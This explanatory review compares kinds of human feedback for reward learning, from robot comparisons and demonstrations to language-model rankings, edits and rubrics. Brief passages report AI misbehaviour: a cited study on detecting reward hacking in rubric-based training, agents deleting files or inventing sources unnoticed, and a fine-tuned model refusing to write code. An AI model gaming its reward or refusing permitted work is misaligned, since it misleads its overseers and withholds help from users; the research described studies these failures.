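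Schiavi and colleagues gave 500 answers themselves in under 40 minutes, or less than 5 seconds each, which is close to the pace of the 2017 contractors. The trained policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses. But the person answering has to know which way a single action should change. Most people can tell that a robot should turn left to avoid a wall, but fewer can tell which way to turn a billiards shot, and hardly anyone could tell how the torques in Hopper's knee should change.

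### Six kinds of simulated feedback

If each kind of answer has its own weakness, several kinds together might do better than any one. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds in ten environments, including Hopper, a robot arm and three driving tasks. Four were marks from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which score a typical combination of situation and action instead of a clip, and comparisons between two descriptions. Programs generated all the feedback from the hidden reward or from expert policies.

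The standard budget was 10,000 items of each kind. At 4 seconds per answer, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 11 hours. To give as many demonstrations, an expert would have to take over the robot in 10,000 saved situations.

With this much feedback, other kinds matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions generally did best and were least affected by random errors, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. No kind came close to training with the true reward in the swimming task or with the four-legged Ant. The success of descriptions would be hard to repeat with human raters, because few people could say what an averaged set of joint angles and torques is worth.

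Comparisons remained relatively useful when the researchers reduced the amount of feedback, but marks and descriptions became noticeably less useful. Metz and colleagues warn that this test may be unfair to marks and descriptions, since both still relied on statistics from the full set of recordings. Even so, this is the result that matters most to anyone paying for human time, because the 2017 contractors gave 700 answers per robot task rather than 10,000.

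To combine the six kinds of feedback, the researchers trained a separate reward model on each and averaged the models' scores. For Half-Cheetah, the average did as well as the best single kind. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single kind and sometimes worse. In earlier trials with Half-Cheetah, every pair that left out corrections did better than either of its kinds alone, and adding corrections usually made the result worse. More variety evidently doesn't help if one source is poor and gets the same weight as the rest.

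### One reward model for four kinds

Baur and colleagues suspected that averaging was part of the problem, since separately trained models may put their scores on different scales. MAVRL trains a single reward model on comparisons, demonstrations, marks and stops together. It combines the probabilities of all the answers, as Jeon and colleagues proposed, but uses a neural network as the reward model. In a grid with a cliff, averaging separate models scored 55 and MAVRL with all four kinds of feedback scored 100, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward.

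Programs again supplied all the feedback, in fixed amounts in the main experiment. The three grid tasks had 64 comparisons, 64 marks, 256 stops and one demonstration. A spacecraft-landing game called LunarLander had 256 each of comparisons, marks and stops, and 32 demonstrations. Adding marks to comparisons raised the score in all six tasks, including from 59 to 92 in the cliff grid and from 48 to 73 in LunarLander. This seems to strongly support giving remote raters a second kind of question.

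However, the combined system also received twice as many answers. In another test, Baur and colleagues gave every combination the same total, 256 items for LunarLander and 64 for the other tasks, and an automatic search chose how to divide them:

| Feedback | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid | Acrobot | CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 | 70 | 75 | 98 | 100 | 48 |
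| Marks | 62 | 65 | 59 | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| Stops | 17 | 15 | 42 | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| Comparisons and marks | 65 | 59 | 76 | 98 | 100 | 41 |
| Comparisons and stops | 46 | 15 | 70 | 98 | 98 | 66 |
| Demonstrations | 45 | 61 | 45 | 100 | 100 | 116 |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | 68 | 60 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Demonstrations and marks | 99 | 88 | 56 | 99 | 100 | 101 |
| All four | 62 | 53 | 46 | 100 | 100 | 112 |

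Many of the averages for the cliff and sparse grids have a standard error of around 10 points, so small differences there mean little. Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and CartPole (balancing a pole) were too easy to show differences between the methods.

With equal totals, comparisons and marks together were not clearly better than comparisons alone. In the sparse and trap grids, comparisons alone did about as well as, or better than, anything else a remote rater could have supplied. Stops helped in LunarLander, but they worked at least as well there on their own. Combining demonstrations with marks produced the most striking gains, nearly solving two of the grids that neither could solve alone.

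A likely reason is that demonstrations and marks leave different parts of the reward unknown. In a grid example, Baur and colleagues found that demonstrations determined the reward along the expert's path but left it uncertain in most other places. Marks identified the goal but showed little about the area around it. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid, though they could overrate places that many clips happened to pass through.

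This test counts a demonstration as one item, even if it takes far longer to give than a mark. The search also scored each division using the true reward, which a real project would not have.

Combining several kinds of feedback can also protect against bad answers. The researchers made the simulated raters' comparisons almost random while the system still treated them as reliable. A system that learned only from comparisons kept a quarter of its score in the sparse grid, and one that learned from all four kinds of feedback kept 90%. Faulty marks or stops also did little damage to the full system, but faulty demonstrations cut its score by half in the sparse grid and by more in the cliff grid. The protection therefore seems to depend heavily on a good demonstration, and the experiment doesn't show whether marks or stops could make up for careless comparisons without one.

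### A robot that explains what it has misunderstood

Demonstrations matter a lot in these mixtures, and a robot may be able to get better ones by telling people what it doesn't know. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the path passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to control the distance.

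The researchers express this by giving each feature i of the task its own reliability βᵢ:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ)).

Here θᵢ is how much the person cares about the feature, and φᵢ(ξ) is its total along the path. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ makes the demonstration equally likely, so the robot learns nothing about that feature. The method looks for such features by checking which ones vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot then names the feature, for instance by saying it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. In simulation, asking about these features usually recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random ones.

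Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. They all knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid the laptop, and avoid people. Before giving three new demonstrations, they either received no guidance, watched the robot perform the task as it had learned it so far, or received an explanation that named the neglected feature. The explanation always named the correct feature, so the study tested how people respond to explanations, not how well the robot detects which feature it has neglected.

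Only explanations improved the learned reward on average, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two conditions made it slightly worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. Most of the difference came from how the system used the demonstrations. After an explanation, the system gave the named feature more weight, on the assumption that people had attended to it. Without this weighting, the explanation condition also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

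So explanations helped mainly by giving the system information about what people were paying attention to. People's own reports support the assumption, since they nearly always emphasised the named feature after an explanation but often misjudged which feature was the problem after watching the robot. Explanations didn't make the work easier. People reported a similar workload in all three conditions and took about 15 to 17 seconds per demonstration. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

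The demonstrations required people to stand beside the arm and move it, but a robot could send the same explanation to a remote rater. It could show two clips that differ mainly in the arm's distance from the laptop and say that the question is about that distance. The rater would then know what to look for, and the robot could better interpret the answer. Merker and colleagues suggest adding comparisons and the user's own words to their method, but their study used only demonstrations.

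### What the extra information costs

Per minute of a rater's time, the best evidence from real people favors short phrases, which took less time than comparisons and led to better results. The large experiments by Metz and Baur and their colleagues can't show which kind of feedback makes the best use of that time, because a simulated rater takes no time to answer.

There is even less evidence on consistency between raters. A simulated rater has no personal scale or vocabulary. In Yang and colleagues' study, each person taught the robot their own preferences, so the ten participants had no reason to agree. The original argument for comparisons still holds for projects that pool answers from many contractors.

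| What the person provides | What the person needs | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| A slider position | A steady sense of "how much better" | An estimate of each person's scale |
| A mark for one clip | A standard that doesn't drift | Cut-offs between the marks |
| The moment a clip goes wrong | An eye for mistakes as they happen | A model of how strict the person is |
| The feature that decided | Awareness of why they chose | A list of features |
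| A short phrase | Ordinary language | Recordings with matching descriptions |
| A direction for one action | Knowledge of the better action's direction | Actions with directions people understand |
| A correction or demonstration | Skill, and a robot or simulator to control | A way for the person to take over |

Sliders, marks, features and phrases work on recordings, so people can still answer from anywhere, at their own pace, even if they can't do the task themselves. The same is true of marking a bad moment, as long as the mistake is visible. People can also give directions remotely, but this takes some of the skill that comparisons don't require. Corrections and demonstrations require both that skill and the equipment, and someone has to be in the room if a real robot arm is guided by hand.

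## Does the trade-off change for language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes this in the same terms as a robot's behaviour. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, each new token is an action, and the finished answer is a trajectory. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

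A remote worker needs a simulator or remote controls to demonstrate a robot's task, but only a keyboard to demonstrate a writing task. Someone who can pick the better of two answers online can also write a better one, edit a bad one or explain what is wrong with it. So the case for comparisons in language models has to rest on skill, speed and consistency.

Whether comparing answers is faster depends on the alternative. Suppose answers are 200 words long, and a worker reads 240 words a minute and types 40. Comparing two answers takes 100 seconds of reading, while typing one takes five minutes. But reading one answer and retyping a 20-word sentence takes 80 seconds, which is faster than comparing two. These figures leave out thinking time, which is probably longest when writing from scratch.

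### Written answers first, rankings second

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, applied the 2017 method to a general-purpose language model, but it never restricted people to preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who supplied both demonstrations and comparisons:

- The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text, learned to imitate them.
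- They ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
- The model then practised on 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked answers. It earned the reward model's scores, minus a penalty for straying from the version that imitated the contractors.

Ranking K answers settles K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,000 rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but many of these follow from the others. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, compared with the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could carry. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by processing all comparisons from the same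 prompt together.

Most of the answers that contractors ranked came from models already trained on demonstrations, so the contractors were choosing between serious attempts to answer. The demonstrations also set the zero point of the reward model's scores, which comparisons cannot determine. The researchers shifted the scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero.

Raters liked the final models best, followed by models that only imitated the demonstrations, then GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and finally plain GPT-3. They even preferred a final model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. Adding comparisons to demonstrations clearly helped, but the main experiments did not include a model trained on comparisons alone, so they can't show how well one would have done.

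### Checks and written criteria

More recent training relies less on human comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese language models, describes training specialist models for different domains. The developers first fine-tuned each specialist, continuing its training on selected examples, and then used reinforcement learning. A single model then learned from the specialists.

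DeepSeek used simple rules or test cases to set the reward where these could check an answer. For other tasks, it dropped the usual reward model, which turns human comparisons into a single score. Instead, it used rubrics (lists of written criteria) and had the language model itself judge the answers. Reinforcement learning improved the same network at both answering and judging. According to the report, this required only a small but varied set of human annotations.

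Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single correct answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that training then depends strongly on the judge's quality. In *APTER* (2026), developers use criteria based on expert knowledge to compute rewards, select examples for imitation, and find and fix particular weaknesses. People can replace or calibrate the AI judge's scores.

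DeepSeek's methods may not be typical. Lambert writes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with the methods for collecting it. Many teams new to the technique skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

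Cost is one reason the trade-off changes for language models. Lambert calls a six-week contract for about $500,000 of preference data small, whereas Christiano and colleagues put the labour for an Atari run at about $36. People now also write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

### What a choice between two long answers leaves out

Suppose someone asks how to clean a bathroom. Answer A is accurate but long-winded. Answer B is shorter and clearer, but one sentence recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. A rater picks A.

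The rater knows which sentence decided the choice, that the difference was large, and that it concerned safety rather than style, but the reward model receives only the choice. It could just as well learn that longer answers are better, and it needs many other pairs to rule this out. If raters often favour length for its own sake, more comparisons will reinforce the error. Lambert's list of known biases in such data includes preferences for wordy answers, flattery, certain formatting and particular openings.

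Some projects collect the missing information but don't train on it. InstructGPT's contractors gave responses an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a response made things up or gave harmful advice. The researchers used these scores and answers to evaluate their models but trained the reward model only on the rankings. Lambert describes an early Anthropic project in which raters used an eight-point scale to show how strongly they preferred one response over another. The developers reduced these ratings to a plain choice before training the reward model.

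Even a simple choice between two responses is noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and disagreement came only from independent mistakes, each contractor would be wrong 16% of the time, and a comparison would provide at most about 0.36 bits of information.

### Explaining the fault

For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues collected three kinds of feedback from the same people. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, a worker chose the better of two machine-written summaries, explained the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The data and the human evaluations cost $40,000.

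To train on explanations, the researchers had a language model rewrite each faulty summary five times and pick the version that seemed to follow the explanation best. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate the chosen rewrites, and trained other copies to imitate the human summaries or the original machine-written ones. They also trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 new summaries.

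Evaluators compared the results with human-written summaries:

| Method | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Unchanged machine summaries | 22.5% |
| Imitating machine summaries | 27.3% |
| Imitating human summaries | 28.9% |
| Imitating rewrites based on explanations | 31.3% |
| Imitating rewrites, then picking the best of 64 | 50.8% |

Explanations beat human summaries by a margin small enough to be chance, since each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. Combining explanations with comparisons did far better, although that figure comes from a separate evaluation.

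Comparisons also worked well on their own. Using a reward model to pick the best of 64 unchanged machine summaries beat all the methods that relied on imitation alone. The test was uneven, because writing 64 summaries takes much more computing than writing one. Still, a plausible reason for the result is that an explanation helps fix one summary, while a reward model can score every new summary the machine writes.

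The rewriting step also lost some of the information. In 57% of cases, the chosen rewrites fixed the fault the worker had named, compared with 31% for rewrites made without the explanation. In a simpler test, models had to remove specified offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters did this exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the next smaller version.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, so they should now lose less of the information in written feedback. But Lambert still lists written feedback among the methods researchers have explored in less detail than comparisons. Rubrics make the same kind of information easier to reuse. For example, the comment "This summary leaves out the ending" can become the criterion "includes the ending", which a judge can apply to every summary.

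### Four emails against 500 comparisons

Demonstrations are especially useful when a model has to learn one person's taste. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten examples of a person's writing. The model first learns to imitate the examples. It then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO ranks the person's text above each of them. As training continues, DITTO also ranks the model's later answers above its earlier ones.

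With four examples and ten machine answers to each, one round produces 40 comparisons without any further human work. Ibarz and colleagues did the same when they ranked an expert's Atari clips above the machine's. This method assumes that the person's work is always better, an assumption that made the machine worse at Breakout. The assumption is safer for personal style, because the person's own writing defines the target.

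In tests with seven texts each from 20 authors, DITTO imitated the authors better on average than plain fine-tuning or prompts that contained the same texts. GPT-4 was the judge in these tests, so the researchers also ran a study with 16 people. Each person provided four emails, which they could write from scratch or edit from a GPT-4 draft. They then compared emails on new topics without knowing which method had produced them:

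| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with instructions the person wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 without guidance | 27.3% |

Many participants were doctoral students who had experience with prompting. Even so, they conveyed their taste better by writing emails than by describing what they wanted.

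One of the researchers then wrote four demonstrations and answered 500 comparisons. When the comparisons came from the ordinary output of Mistral 7B, a small language model, training on them brought it no closer to DITTO's results. Neither answer in a pair sounded like the researcher, so the choices gave little information about the researcher's style. When the model had first learned from the demonstrations, comparisons helped, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO. Answering 500 comparisons at 30 seconds each would take more than four hours.

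This agrees with the results from Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons could not teach behaviour that the machine never produced. But the data come from one person, who helped to design DITTO. As a side effect of training, the models often refused to write programs, and one replied that it had no idea how to write code. The researchers avoided this by switching off the personal adjustments for unrelated tasks. GPT-4 and Mistral 7B are now old models, and newer ones may need less help to copy a style.

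### Learning one reward from both

InstructGPT used demonstrations to train the policy and comparisons to train the reward model. Li and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because demonstrations also show what people want. Their method looks for the reward parameters θ that maximise

w₁ L₁(π_θ) + L₂(R_θ).

Here R_θ is the reward function and π_θ is the policy that scores highest on it, after a penalty for straying from the starting policy. L₁ measures how well the policy predicts the demonstrations, L₂ measures how well the reward function predicts the comparisons, and w₁ is the weight given to the demonstrations. If w₁ is 0, the reward depends only on comparisons, as in the usual method.

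An invented example shows what can go wrong when the two are separate. A prompt has three possible answers: A, B and C. Of ten people who demonstrate, six write A, three write B and one writes C. The comparisons use answers from an older model that never wrote A. In ten comparisons between B and C, raters choose B eight times.

A model that imitates the demonstrations writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The reward model learns to score B above C by log 4, or 1.39, but gets no information about A. Suppose it happens to give A the same score as C. With a penalty of strength 1, reinforcement learning multiplies B's share by four relative to the others. The model now writes B 63% of the time and C 5%, while A, the answer most people wrote, falls to 32% even though no rater ever rejected it.

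If the two kinds of data count equally and the model starts with equal probabilities for the answers, the joint method gives A 60%, B 31% and C 9%. The comparisons refine the split between B and C without changing A's share.

Li and colleagues report large improvements over existing methods on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data is scarce or poor. The method may need considerably more computing because the policy and the reward function have to change together. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a later treatment of the mathematics, still presents joint training as a way to bridge the two approaches. It also notes that a reward learned from diverse data can be more robust.

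### Edits that people make anyway

When someone asks a language model for an email and then fixes the draft, they correct the model without being asked to teach it. The user and the model are also working on the same document for the same purpose, much as in an assistance game. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT, by contrast, had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that a single edit can serve as three kinds of feedback:

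- The edited text is a demonstration.
- The edited text is better than the draft, which makes a comparison.
- The amount of editing measures how bad the draft was, which works like a score.

When a user edits a language model's draft, the most useful way to train on the edit depends on how thorough the user was. If they fixed everything, the edited text is a good example for the model to imitate. It is a poor example if they fixed only the worst sentence, but in both cases the model can still learn from the comparison, because the edited text is better than the draft.

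Misra and colleagues justify treating edits as comparisons by assuming that people tend to edit towards better text. Suppose an ideal assistant would write version 2 four times as often as version 1. Under their assumption, a user is four times as likely to change version 1 into version 2 as the reverse. If the actual assistant produces both versions equally often, 80% of the edits between them go towards version 2, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

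The researchers tested this with a language model in the role of the user. It had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting, which varied with the type of text. A thorough user edited for all its preferences, and a casual one for only some of them. The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. In each test, a thorough user then edited 200 new drafts. The table shows how much editing these needed relative to their length, so lower is better:

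| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, casual edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, casual edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Learn from comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation barely improved the summaries when the training edits were casual. Comparisons worked better with casual edits, but with thorough edits they made the summaries worse than no training. Using both kinds of feedback at once worked far better for summaries, though not for emails. The system in the last row keeps all the trained models and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. It never did best, but it avoided very bad results.

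The simulated casual user edited to satisfy a random subset of its preferences and ignored the rest. A real person in a hurry may ignore all of their preferences and send a mediocre email unchanged, which the model would count as approval. Misra and colleagues leave a study with real people to future work.

### Where comparisons keep their advantage

People can recognise a good answer they could not have written, just as they can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one, so comparisons can improve a model more than imitation can. Lambert calls the ease of judging one of the core intuitions behind preference data, and adds that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, not correct.

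In Scheurer and colleagues' experiments, human summaries usually beat those from a model trained to imitate them. A model that had learned from explanations matched the human writers with the addition of a reward model trained on comparisons. DITTO can in theory also exceed its demonstrator, but it does so by turning demonstrations into comparisons.

Comparisons also transfer fairly well between people. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and of contractors in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Demonstrations from many writers are harder to combine when each writer has a different style.

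Pooling, however, loses information about individual taste. If half of all readers like jokes in their emails and half dislike them, a reward model without information about the reader can only learn a compromise. Shaikh and colleagues blame this kind of training for the generic tone of many chatbots. Comparisons themselves suit questions of taste well, as long as each person's answers are kept separate. People often know which of two poems they prefer without being able to write either or explain why. A rubric would miss such a preference because it can include only what somebody has put into words.

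Comparisons go out of date faster than demonstrations. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one, so people have to keep collecting new comparisons as the model trains. A well-written demonstration remains a good example whichever model learns from it.

### When the answer is a day's work

Language models increasingly work as agents, which search for information, run programs and change files over many steps. This weakens two arguments for comparisons, that they are quick and that they require little skill. If a run has 300 steps and a rater needs 10 seconds to understand each, reading two runs takes 100 minutes, and the comparison yields at most 1 bit of information. Many raters would also lack the knowledge to follow the runs.

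Raters who look only at the final results might miss a deleted file or an invented source. They could instead compare short excerpts, as in 2017, but would have to guess whether a step helped. Demonstrations also become expensive, because an expert may need a whole day to record one.

Developers have therefore looked for ways to judge a run in parts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training for research agents that write long reports. An AI judge scores each report on every criterion from 0 to 4, and the system divides the scores by 4 to get values sᵢ between 0 and 1. With wᵢ for the importance of criterion i, the main part of the reward is

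Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a report scores 4 out of 4 for covering the evidence, 1 for stating what is uncertain and 2 for comparing explanations, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Dividing each score by 4 and taking the weighted average gives a reward of (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.5) / 6, or 0.67. The separate scores show that the report's main weakness is how it handles uncertainty, which a comparison of two reports would not reveal. The total reward also includes smaller rewards for format, citations and use of search tools.

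*RUBAS* (2026) uses rubrics to assess the safety of an agent's entire run. It argues that automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, but many real tasks require judging several qualities at once.

People still have to make sure the judge is right, and they can check only a small sample. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers added a bias to some rewards and compared them with those of an unbiased AI judge. To test that judge, two of them scored answers from 24 randomly chosen points in training. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the same rubrics as the judge, so the close match shows that it applied the criteria much as people would, but not whether the criteria covered everything that mattered.

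A user who is present can correct an agent while it works, which a remote rater can't do. If the agent starts to rewrite the wrong file, the user can stop it and type one sentence saying which file they meant. This takes a few seconds and keeps the rest of the run from being wasted. Someone who later compares two finished runs may need an hour to find the same mistake.
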